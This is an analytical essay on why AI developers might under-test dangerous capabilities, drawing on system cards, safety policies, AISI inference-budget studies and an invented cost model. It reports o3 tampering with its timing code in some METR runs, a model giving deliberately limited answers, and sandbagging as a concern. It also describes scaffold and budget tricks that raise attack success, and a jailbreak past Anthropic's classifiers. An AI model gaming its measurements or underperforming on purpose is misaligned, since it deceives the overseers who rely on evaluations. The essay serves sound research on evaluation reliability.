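# Developers' incentives to under-elicit dangerous capabilities while showcasing general ones

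## How tests for dangerous capabilities work and what their scores trigger

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model before releasing it. Some tests, called general benchmarks, measure ordinary abilities such as coding or mathematics, and developers publish the scores to attract users and investors. Other tests, called hazard evaluations, check whether a model has abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon.

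Developers normally run both general benchmarks and hazard evaluations on their own models. A high benchmark score is good publicity, but a high hazard score can oblige the developer to pay for safeguards before selling the model. This raises the suspicion that developers work harder to bring out impressive abilities than dangerous ones. The result would be under-elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that yields a lower score than a capable and motivated user could obtain.

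### What the tests contain

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers that come up most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. AI research is included because a model that speeds it up could produce new dangers faster than people can check for them.

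Testers can't cause these harms in order to test for them, so they use a harmless stand-in. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks the procedure into four steps: specify the risk, build a "proxy task" that resembles it, get the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolate from that performance to the risk.

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a new model. OpenAI (2025) published one in April 2025 for o3 and o4-mini. Both models are long out of date, but the card has an example from each field.

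In cybersecurity, the standard proxy is the capture-the-flag exercise. Someone hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program or server, and the contestant has to break in and read it. OpenAI collected more than 100 public challenges, sorted them into high-school, college and professional levels, and gave its models a Linux computer with common hacking tools. Given 12 attempts at each challenge, o3 solved 89% of the high-school challenges, 68% of the college ones and 59% of the professional ones.

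The biology example is ProtocolQA, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. Each question presents a published lab procedure with a serious mistake added, along with the failed result, and the test-taker has to give the fix. In an invented example, a recipe for copying DNA sets the step that should separate the two strands at 50°C instead of 95°C, and no copies appear. The answer isn't dangerous, but a person trying to grow a pathogen would also have to fix failed experiments. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions so that the model had to write an answer instead of picking one from a list, and 19 scientists with PhDs took the same test. The median scientist scored 42%, and the experts' consensus scored 54%. Every version of o3 and o4-mini scored below the consensus, and only one, an o3 with web access and no refusal training, reached the median.

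To test AI research skills, METR has a machine-learning engineering task in which the model must speed up a program that performs one operation on a graphics chip. OpenAI tests whether models can reproduce code changes that its engineers had already made, and o3 succeeded 44% of the time. OpenAI also has models replicate 20 published AI papers from scratch, and o3 earned 18% of the marks.

### Why a score is a lower bound

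All of these numbers depend on both the model and elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance through prompts, tools, extra attempts, more computation or further training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps.

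Write *s(m)* for the score that a model gets under elicitation method *m*. Testers try some methods and report the best result. A determined user may find others, so:

$$\max_{m \,\in\, \text{tried}} s(m) \;\le\; \max_{m \,\in\, \text{possible}} s(m)$$

Safety depends on what a model can do, which may be more than its published score shows. A tester can show that a model can reach a dangerous level of capability by finding one method that gets it there, but showing that it cannot requires ruling out every method, including those nobody has invented yet. A failed attempt may therefore mean only that the tester did not find the right method.

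The gap between the two sides can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, could exploit a common kind of software flaw. It first succeeded 5% of the time. Another team then built a better scaffold and, without any change to the model, its success rate rose to 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several.

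A successful run doesn't always prove that a model has the ability being tested. A model with web access may look up the answer, which is why OpenAI left web-browsing runs out of its capture-the-flag results. A model may also cheat. METR caught o3 tampering with the code that measured its speed in 5 of 24 runs of the graphics-chip task, and it scores successful cheating as zero. Finally, an ability shown in a simplified exercise may not carry over to a real network.

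Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests fundamentally establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, and that no amount of testing with current methods can establish an upper bound. Redwood Research is more optimistic about misuse by people. If the testers have more skill and labour than the attackers they stand in for, such as a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists, those attackers will probably fail to extract anything the testers couldn't. This upper bound is temporary because scaffolds and training methods improve, so the developer must repeat the tests and keep the model itself from leaking.

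The two positions are closer than they look, because Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle outdo attackers and doubt only that current testing does so. Both sides also treat sandbagging, deliberate underperformance by the model, as a separate problem. For human misuse, Redwood's version seems more useful because it replaces "the model cannot do this" with a claim that evidence can support, namely that particular attackers with particular resources cannot get the model to do it today. But the reliability of that claim depends on how much effort goes into the test, which the developer decides.

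### Thresholds and safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous abilities to safeguards. The first appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Only seven included a commitment on elicitation. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess such thresholds.

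OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three "tracked categories". In shortened form they are:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
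| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Automates AI research fully |

A model rated High needs safeguards before release and tighter security around the model itself. If a model is rated Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development too.

No cell in that table corresponds to a single test score. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The panel weighs all the evidence and is not bound by a pass mark. It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper investigation. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the panel's members, receives its recommendations, makes the final decision and can act without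 the panel. A board committee can review that decision, and the board may reverse it. OpenAI then publishes the system card, but may cut material to protect safety or intellectual property.

### One decision, followed through

The o3 card was OpenAI's first under this version of the framework. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that o3 and o4-mini were below High in all three categories, so the models did not need a formal report on safeguards. OpenAI still added safeguards, including a monitor that could block answers on biological and chemical weapons.

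In cybersecurity, the stated reason was that neither model did well enough on the professional challenges or could break through a simulated company network. An outsider might wonder why solving 59% of the professional challenges was not enough. The network exercise is the better argument, since the High threshold is about carrying out whole operations. In that exercise, the models failed when given only the goal or the goal with hints, and succeeded only when the testers gave them part of the solution as code. On AI research, the card's reason was that the models handled well-specified coding tasks but did poorly on open-ended ones.

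Biology was the closest call. The card warned that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

In all three findings, the developer inferred a lack of ability from a lack of success, and it cautioned in the same card that better elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance". The two are consistent, because a company has to decide on the evidence it has. But the finding "below High" depends on a judgement that the testers tried hard enough, and the people who made that judgement worked for the developer.

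Five outside organisations tested the models before launch: the American and British government AI institutes, METR, and two smaller groups, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI decided what they could see and for how long. METR's work spanned 15 days and used earlier versions of the models. The arrangement was similar for a much newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13. It received a version with the biological safeguards removed, which matters a great deal for elicitation, and published its own summary afterwards.

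Later models reached the thresholds that o3 had not. In July 2025, three months after the o3 card, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat a model from the o3 family as High in biology and chemistry, and it activated the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for an earlier Astra model and would slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI had not yet shown that the model could do what the threshold describes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how, within weeks, the company declared the Critical threshold met after the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into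 working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its protections, and then judged them sufficient. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was working on a new version of the framework.

### How a general benchmark differs

In SWE-bench Verified, a typical general benchmark, a model is given real bug reports from public software projects and writes fixes, which are checked against tests it cannot see. OpenAI ran 477 of these tasks for the o3 card, using its own scaffold, and reported a best score of 71%, which it described as state of the art.

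Benchmarks of general capabilities work much like hazard evaluations. The developer picks the scaffold, runs the test and publishes the score, which is a lower bound on what the model could do with better elicitation. The difference is that the developer wants a high score on a general benchmark. If poor elicitation lowers a coding score by ten points, the product looks worse than it is, so the company has a strong reason to improve the elicitation.

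The two kinds of test sometimes overlap. The o3 card lists SWE-bench Verified as a hazard evaluation, under AI self-improvement, because a model that can repair software can also help to build AI. In that category, a high score can both impress customers and count towards a threshold, so the developer has reasons to want both a high score and a low one. OpenAI also did not use less generous settings for every hazard test. It counted a capture-the-flag challenge as solved if o3 succeeded within 12 attempts, while its SWE-bench score was the average success rate of a single attempt.

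## The incentive argument, premise by premise

The suspicion that developers search harder for impressive abilities than for dangerous ones rests on an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A high score on a hazard evaluation costs the developer money.
2. A high score on a general benchmark earns the developer money.
3. The developer decides how hard to push each test.
4. Outsiders rarely catch weak testing.
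5. Therefore, developers will understate hazard scores relative to general ones.

The argument doesn't require developers to lie. A company could report every score truthfully and still mislead by spending a month on the scaffold for a coding benchmark and an afternoon on the one for a hacking test. Both scores would be lower bounds, but the hacking score would be further below what the model can do.

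### What a high hazard score costs

The best public figures are for classifiers, small AI models that watch conversations with a larger model and block dangerous ones. Anthropic uses them to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that both effects limited how widely the system could be deployed. The replacement adds about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. It uses less computation because it screens in two stages. A probe that needs very little computation reads signals the main model already produces, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier.

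Out of a million harmless requests, wrong refusals therefore fell from about 3,800 to 500. But these totals don't show how the refusals are distributed among users. If, hypothetically, 1% of requests concerned biology and all the wrong refusals were among them, 500 refusals would be 5% of the biology requests, and a research laboratory would notice. Complaints of this kind seem to matter commercially. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its top model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

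Classifiers also take up staff time. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, listed some of the work: engineers have to build the classifiers into each product and maintain them as it changes, other staff have to answer complaints and decide on exemption requests, and partners who sell Claude on their own platforms have to run the same classifiers.

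Security is a separate expense, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run the model without any classifier. Anthropic therefore put much of its effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew people away from duller security work the company also needed.

Delay may be the largest cost of all, because a model that is not on sale earns nothing. OpenAI accepted such a delay with Astra. But weak safeguards can also cause delay, so a company that saves money on safeguards may lose more when they fail. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes how a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, led the US government to impose export controls. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned on July 1, 2026, with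 a classifier that blocks the trick in over 99% of cases.

The total cost depends on the threshold. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-3, which the company activated in May 2025, includes the classifiers and the tighter security. In the February announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had managed ASL-3 alone and at "reasonable costs" to its operations, but that the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for any one company. As an example, it cited a security standard described by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers and which RAND judged "currently not possible". The premise is therefore fairly weak for the thresholds that companies have already dealt with in biology, and much stronger for the ones above them.

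Some dangerous capabilities also bring in money. Customers who want to find flaws in their own software will pay for a model that is good at hacking, which is part of the appeal of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. There is no comparable market for help with growing pathogens, although skill in ordinary biology sells well and overlaps with it.

Sceptics sometimes add that warning people a model is dangerous is itself a form of advertising, since a model that could bring down a power grid must be very capable. This is hard to test because a company that sincerely believed its warning would publish the same one. The advertising theory best explains warnings that require no sacrifice from the company. It explains less when the company also delays the product or makes it more annoying to use.

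### What a high benchmark score earns

The revenue from a high benchmark score is hard to estimate because better models usually both score higher and sell better. Sales would therefore correlate with scores even if customers ignored the scores.

The argument does not require an exact figure, only that a higher score on a general benchmark helps the company or at least does not harm it. This is usually true except in AI research, where tests of general and dangerous capabilities overlap.

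Customers' own checks are only a partial objection to the incentive argument, because they make general scores more trustworthy but not hazard scores. A software firm can try a new model on its own bugs within a day, and will remember if the advertised score was far too high. This discourages exaggeration, but it also gives the developer another reason to find the prompts and scaffold that make the model work well, since customers benefit from them too. No customer runs the biological weapons tests to see whether the model is more capable than advertised.

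### Who decides how hard to push

The first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to use 1% of compute for elicitation. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from potential attackers. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead asked its staff for an argument that the model was far enough from the threshold. The company had sensible reasons, since methods go out of date and a fixed list of tests can miss new dangers. But outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic has matched a hypothetical attacker's effort, whereas they could have checked whether it spent 1% of compute.

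In the same month, Anthropic admitted that some of its hazard evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N (letting the model try a task several times and keeping the best attempt) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking it to reason step by step before answering). The admission is still on the page where the company logs changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

Omissions like these can matter a lot. If a model solves a task on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in ten tries is

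$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

A tester who allows one attempt would report a 10% success rate, while an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a working answer would reach 65%. It is unknown whether the omission had any such effect at Anthropic. The company judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and began to track the gaps.

The admission shows that a leading developer could run its hazard tests without using standard techniques or needing outside approval. It doesn't show that Anthropic wanted low scores. The company found the problem in its own review and published it. In the same review, it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late because its teams had used the time to improve elicitation.

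Practical constraints also limit how differently a developer can treat its two kinds of test. Once engineers have built a good scaffold for coding, using it for a hacking exercise takes little extra work, and leaving it out would look odd to the colleagues who built it. This limit is weaker in biology, where good elicitation needs specialists and sometimes a laboratory.

### Whether outsiders would notice

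To catch weak testing, an outsider has to get a higher score from the same model and then show that the developer could have got that score too. The second part is difficult because a better result six months later may depend on a scaffold that did not exist when the developer ran its test. The developer can then say, perhaps truthfully, that it did its best.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. It must bring in an outside reviewer only if the report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating research and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, can also ask for a review. A yearly outside check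 covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, concluded that the system still relies largely on self-reporting.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) goes further, claiming that developers design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch. It gives no data on how developers test, so this restates the suspicion without supporting it. Its comparison with other industries is more useful. Aircraft makers need independent certification, and companies need outside auditors, because the people who prepare the figures gain from flattering ones. Regulators did not wait for proof that a particular firm had cheated before imposing these requirements.

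Several things weaken the incentive to under-elicit. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, and a developer that has rated a model safe will often release it with fewer blocks, which makes it easier to probe. Employees can see more than the public. Anthropic has promised to show the unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, to accept anonymous complaints and not to use contracts to stop people from raising safety concerns. Karnofsky gives a small example of how publication itself can restrain a company: when colleagues proposed loosening the classifiers, someone would often point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report.

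Legal risk is another deterrent, since a developer that lies about its results may be held liable. But it is easier to hold a developer liable for a false statement than for a lack of effort, because a statement like "The model solved 20% of the tasks" is true even if the testers gave up early.

### Whether developers feel the pressure

All this makes it plausible that developers have an incentive to under-elicit dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky's post is the best public evidence that people inside one developer felt that incentive.

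Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy tied its higher thresholds to safeguards that it had not fully defined. People at the company generally understood these to include protection against state-backed thieves. The thresholds covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the safeguards in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

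He wrote that declaring a threshold crossed "could be extremely damaging to the company" while doing the public little visible good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Karnofsky is not neutral. He led the work on the new policy, cited the pressure as one of his arguments for it, and has an obvious reason to defend the company's past decisions. Still, someone whose main job was this policy has said publicly that it distorted his employer's assessment of risk, which is awkward to admit. His account of the pressure seems more reliable than his view that it changed nothing, because people are poor judges of how much pressure has influenced them.

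By his account, the pressure also had little to do with greed. He believed that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful rivals would carry on and the world would be no safer. A conscientious employee who believes this has a reason to hope for a low score, so hiring people who care about safety is only a partial remedy.

The pressure could have an effect even if everyone's judgments were reasonable. In its February announcement, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a study ends, stronger models are on the market. A careful person could defend either verdict in these conditions, so a slight preference for one may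 decide the outcome.

In biology, Anthropic chose caution and switched on ASL-3. That speaks well of the company, but ASL-3 was a level whose requirements it could meet. The higher thresholds would have been a harder test, and Anthropic changed the policy before reaching them.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, made a high score much less burdensome for the company. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a threshold required a matching set of safeguards, and Anthropic was supposed to pause if it didn't have them, with an exception in case competitors ignored such limits. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, moved the more demanding security standards into its recommendations for the industry, and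 dropped the commitment to pause.

Under version 3.4, in force by July 2026, a model crosses one threshold if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic then promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, along with advice to policymakers. A model crosses another threshold if it automates AI research, in which case Anthropic promises security research, close monitoring of its own development work and published reports. It commits to delay only when it has a model that automates AI research and a clear lead over its competitors, or when all the competitors with comparable models have shown strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

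Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier under these terms, because a frank answer no longer triggers a self-imposed penalty. Williams and Freund agree that the old thresholds gave Anthropic a reason not to declare them crossed, and on balance they prefer candour to a promise that the company would probably not have kept. But they also think that without the promise Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. When a score has fewer consequences, the company has less reason to understate it, but even an accurate score then gives the public less protection.

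A developer can also avoid crossing a threshold by moving it, a possibility that the episode raises and the numbered argument omits. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its lower threshold for AI research, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one, which Anthropic has since redefined twice. Evasion isn't the obvious explanation, because Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had found the threshold uncrossed. But better testing would not have prevented a company from moving a threshold to avoid crossing it.

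### A model with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how the premises fit together. All the figures in it are invented.

A developer has a new model that may have crossed a threshold. If tests find a crossing, the developer must spend $50 million on safeguards. Ordinary testing has a 20% chance of finding one, and an extra $1 million of elicitation would raise the chance to 50%. If the extra elicitation raises no false alarms, the additional 30 percentage points come from real crossings that ordinary testing would miss.

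Call the cost of the safeguards *S*, the cost of the extra testing *c*, and the increase in the chance of finding a crossing *d*. The expected cost of testing harder is

$$c + dS = 1 + 0.3 \times 50 = 16 \text{ million dollars}$$

Only $1 million of this is the price of the tests. The other $15 million is the price of what they might find.

Now suppose that outsiders expose a missed crossing with probability *q*, and that exposure costs the developer a penalty *F* in fines, lost customers and embarrassment. Testing harder pays only if the penalty it avoids is larger than the cost:

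$$q\,d\,F > c + dS \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F > \frac{S}{q} + \frac{c}{q\,d}$$

If outsiders catch one missed crossing in four, the penalty has to exceed 200 + 13.3, or about $213 million, which is more than four times the cost of the safeguards. If exposure forces the developer to install the safeguards, their $50 million cost counts towards that total, and the other losses must exceed about $163 million.

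| Chance that outsiders expose a missed crossing | Penalty needed to make hard testing pay |
|---|---|
| 5% | $1,067 million |
| 25% | $213 million |
| 50% | $107 million |
| 100% | $53 million |

Making the tests cheaper hardly reduces the required penalty. Even if the extra elicitation were free, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million at a 25% chance of exposure. Doubling the chance of exposure halves the required penalty, as does halving the combined cost of the tests and safeguards. Version 3.0 reduced that combined cost by lowering *S*.

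The model assumes that the company cares only about money. Suppose instead that its managers would give up some profit to avoid releasing a dangerous AI model without safeguards. If they value avoiding such a release at more than about $53 million, they will test hard even without outside enforcement. A penalty that applies one time in four would have to be four times as large to have the same effect, because the managers would bear their own loss at every missed crossing, whether or not anyone found out. Their concern is the best reason to doubt that the incentive to under-elicit always prevails, but new managers may not share it.

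### Three predictions

**The incentive is strongest when ordinary testing puts a model just below a threshold and better testing might put it above.** OpenAI's o3 was in that position in biology. The incentive depends on *d*, the chance that better testing will change the verdict. If the model is so weak that the extra million raises the chance of finding a crossing from 0% to only 1%, the expected bill for safeguards rises by $0.5 million, compared with $15 million in the example. The same is true if the model is so strong that even careless testing finds the crossing 99% of the time. Readers should therefore want the most detail about elicitation when a developer reports a near miss.

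**The incentive disappears once the developer adopts the safeguards anyway.** Finding that the model has crossed the threshold then adds no safeguard costs, and testing harder costs only the $1 million. When Anthropic and other companies adopted biological safeguards as a precaution, they removed most of their reason to prefer a low score at that threshold. The incentive returns if the company considers withdrawing the safeguards, since classifiers cost money to run and annoy customers. It also returns at the next threshold, where the safeguards have not been built and are probably more expensive.

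**It reverses where the dangerous ability sells.** Suppose that proof of the ability brings in extra revenue *B*. The expected cost of testing harder becomes

$$c + d(S - B)$$

With *B* at $80 million, this is 1 + 0.3 × (50 − 80), or minus $8 million, so the developer gains by pushing the test as hard as it can. It breaks even at about $53 million of extra revenue. This is most likely to happen with hacking. OpenAI's declaration that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity fits the prediction, but it fits equally well with the company following its own policy at some expense. If the prediction is right, the same developer could test thoroughly for hacking and gently for biology, and an average over all its hazard scores would hide the difference.

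## How a score comes out too low, and how a motive would show

An outsider checking the incentive argument against real scores needs to know how testing produces a low score and which low scores would point to a motive. Developers control six main settings: the token budget, the number of attempts, the tools and scaffold, whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, which version of the model is tested, and how the testers combine several runs into one number.

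### The settings

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, and the token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write on a task before the test stops it. A model that works in steps uses up its budget quickly because it rereads the history of its work at every step. When the budget runs out, the testers record a failure, even if the model was one command away from the answer.

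Testers can give a model extra attempts by restarting the task from scratch, or by telling it when a submitted answer is wrong and letting it continue. Continuing suits long tasks such as breaking into a network, where restarting would lose hours of progress.

The scaffold can matter as much as the model. In its system card for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that the model scored 39% on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified with a public scaffold called Agentless, and 61% with OpenAI's own tools. On another test in the same card, which asked the model to reproduce code changes by OpenAI's engineers, it scored 0%. OpenAI suspected that the model had misunderstood how to call its tools, since it often tried to use one that did not exist, despite constant correction. Such a score is a poor measure of the model's engineering skill.

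A new model can also score too low if its developer tests it with prompts tuned for an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that Opus 4 scored 0.355 on a set of AI research tasks, below the 0.440 of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older and generally weaker model. Anthropic thought one reason might be that its staff had tuned the prompts mainly for Sonnet 3.7. The company had decided in advance that any score under 0.6 would rule out the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, so it counted the result as reassuring. Better prompts would probably not have raised Opus 4's score to 0.6.

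Refusals lower a model's score even when it could have answered correctly. If a model could answer 70% of a set of virology questions but refuses 30% of the set at random, it will score 49%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2-thinking seemed to do worse than related models on questions about making biological weapons because it refused 30% of them or gave deliberately limited answers. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes, which would raise the 49% in the example to 79%. This cautious rule means the scores OpenAI publishes can be lower than the ones it acts on.

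Developers test a model repeatedly during training, so the version they test may be weaker than the one they release. Anthropic dealt with this for Opus 4 by testing several snapshots, some without safety training, and giving its decision-makers all the scores from every snapshot.

Finally, testers have to turn several runs into one number. On one of Anthropic's tasks, Opus 4 had to speed up a program that trains a small language model, and the threshold was an average speed-up of four times. The model averaged about three, although its best runs beat four. Anthropic recorded it as below the threshold, but it would have been above if Anthropic had used the best run instead of the average. Both methods can be sensible. OpenAI passes a model on a simulated network attack if at least one of 16 trials succeeds, which suits an attacker who can try again. For attacks on web applications, it averages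 three runs, partly because defenders are more likely to notice an attacker who keeps failing.

A safety framework may not specify how much effort the developer will put into elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on elicitation because its policy promised to avoid underestimating its models' capabilities but didn't show that the developer's effort would match a likely attacker's.

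### What larger budgets revealed

The best evidence on any single setting comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) summarizes the work.

The researchers tested three Anthropic models and three OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five general benchmarks with the same plain scaffold. They raised the token budget to between 5 and 30 million per run. When a model's working memory filled up, the scaffold replaced the older history with a summary so the model could continue. Each model attempted each task in ten runs and could submit up to 999 answers per run. It learned whether each answer was right in five of the runs, and only that the answer had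 been saved in the other five.

For cybersecurity, the researchers reused AISI's earlier results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and from five models attempting one long attack on a simulated network. They plotted how much each model had solved by each point in its budget. If a model's curve is still rising when the budget ends, its final score is only a lower bound.

Raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Scores on ordinary benchmarks can therefore also be too low, even though developers want them to be high. Published software scores are less distorted than this gain suggests, because testers often already use more than a million tokens. The table compares the usual published budgets with the study's larger ones. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

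| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

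The generous budgets for software fit the incentive argument, since many customers pay for coding. The other rows fit it less well. Companies also advertise mathematics scores, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath when it launched o3-mini, yet the usual budget produced scores about 12 points lower than a larger budget did. That figure is uncertain, because the gain varied widely between models and the researchers used only 12 FrontierMath problems. But the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was about as large and came from 100 questions.

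In cybersecurity, AISI expressed the effect of a larger token budget as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks when the budget ran out, so even the higher estimates may be too low.

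The horizon moves this much because the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person needs. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also make better use of large budgets than older ones, so a cap that hid little capability a year ago can hide a lot today.

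AISI had chosen the 2.5-million cap itself and used it in earlier estimates of how fast hacking ability was growing, warning that the results might be too low. AISI has no model to sell and no safeguards to pay for, yet its settings understated the horizon by a factor of about seven. A developer that had used the same cap would look suspicious in hindsight, even though it had only done what a respected government tester did.

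That excuse gets weaker with time. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, the average run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10. At that price, running each of the 71 tasks five times would cost about $3,550. Now that the effect is public, the price of tokens is a poor reason for a large developer to stop this kind of test early.

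More tokens barely improved scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that testers grade against doctors' criteria. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that long runs help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and a model giving medical advice usually can't. McFadyen and colleagues found that extra submissions did help, raising the share of HealthBench answers above a fixed mark by 14 points.

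This may matter for biology, where many hazard evaluations are written questions. If those questions are like HealthBench, a tester will learn little by letting the model run for longer, and weak testing is more likely to involve refusals, poor prompts or too few attempts.

However, the researchers measured these gains by giving credit if any of a model's submissions was right, even when the model had no way to identify the right one. This is fair in hacking, because a captured flag proves success. In medicine or biology, someone would have to recognise the good answer among the bad ones. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

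### The o1 system card

OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024 with a system card that reported hazard evaluations of an earlier version. Readers became suspicious because o1 appeared to do worse on some tests than o1-preview, the model it replaced. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run those tests on a version that was worse at following instructions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* collects the exchange and criticises the company over it.

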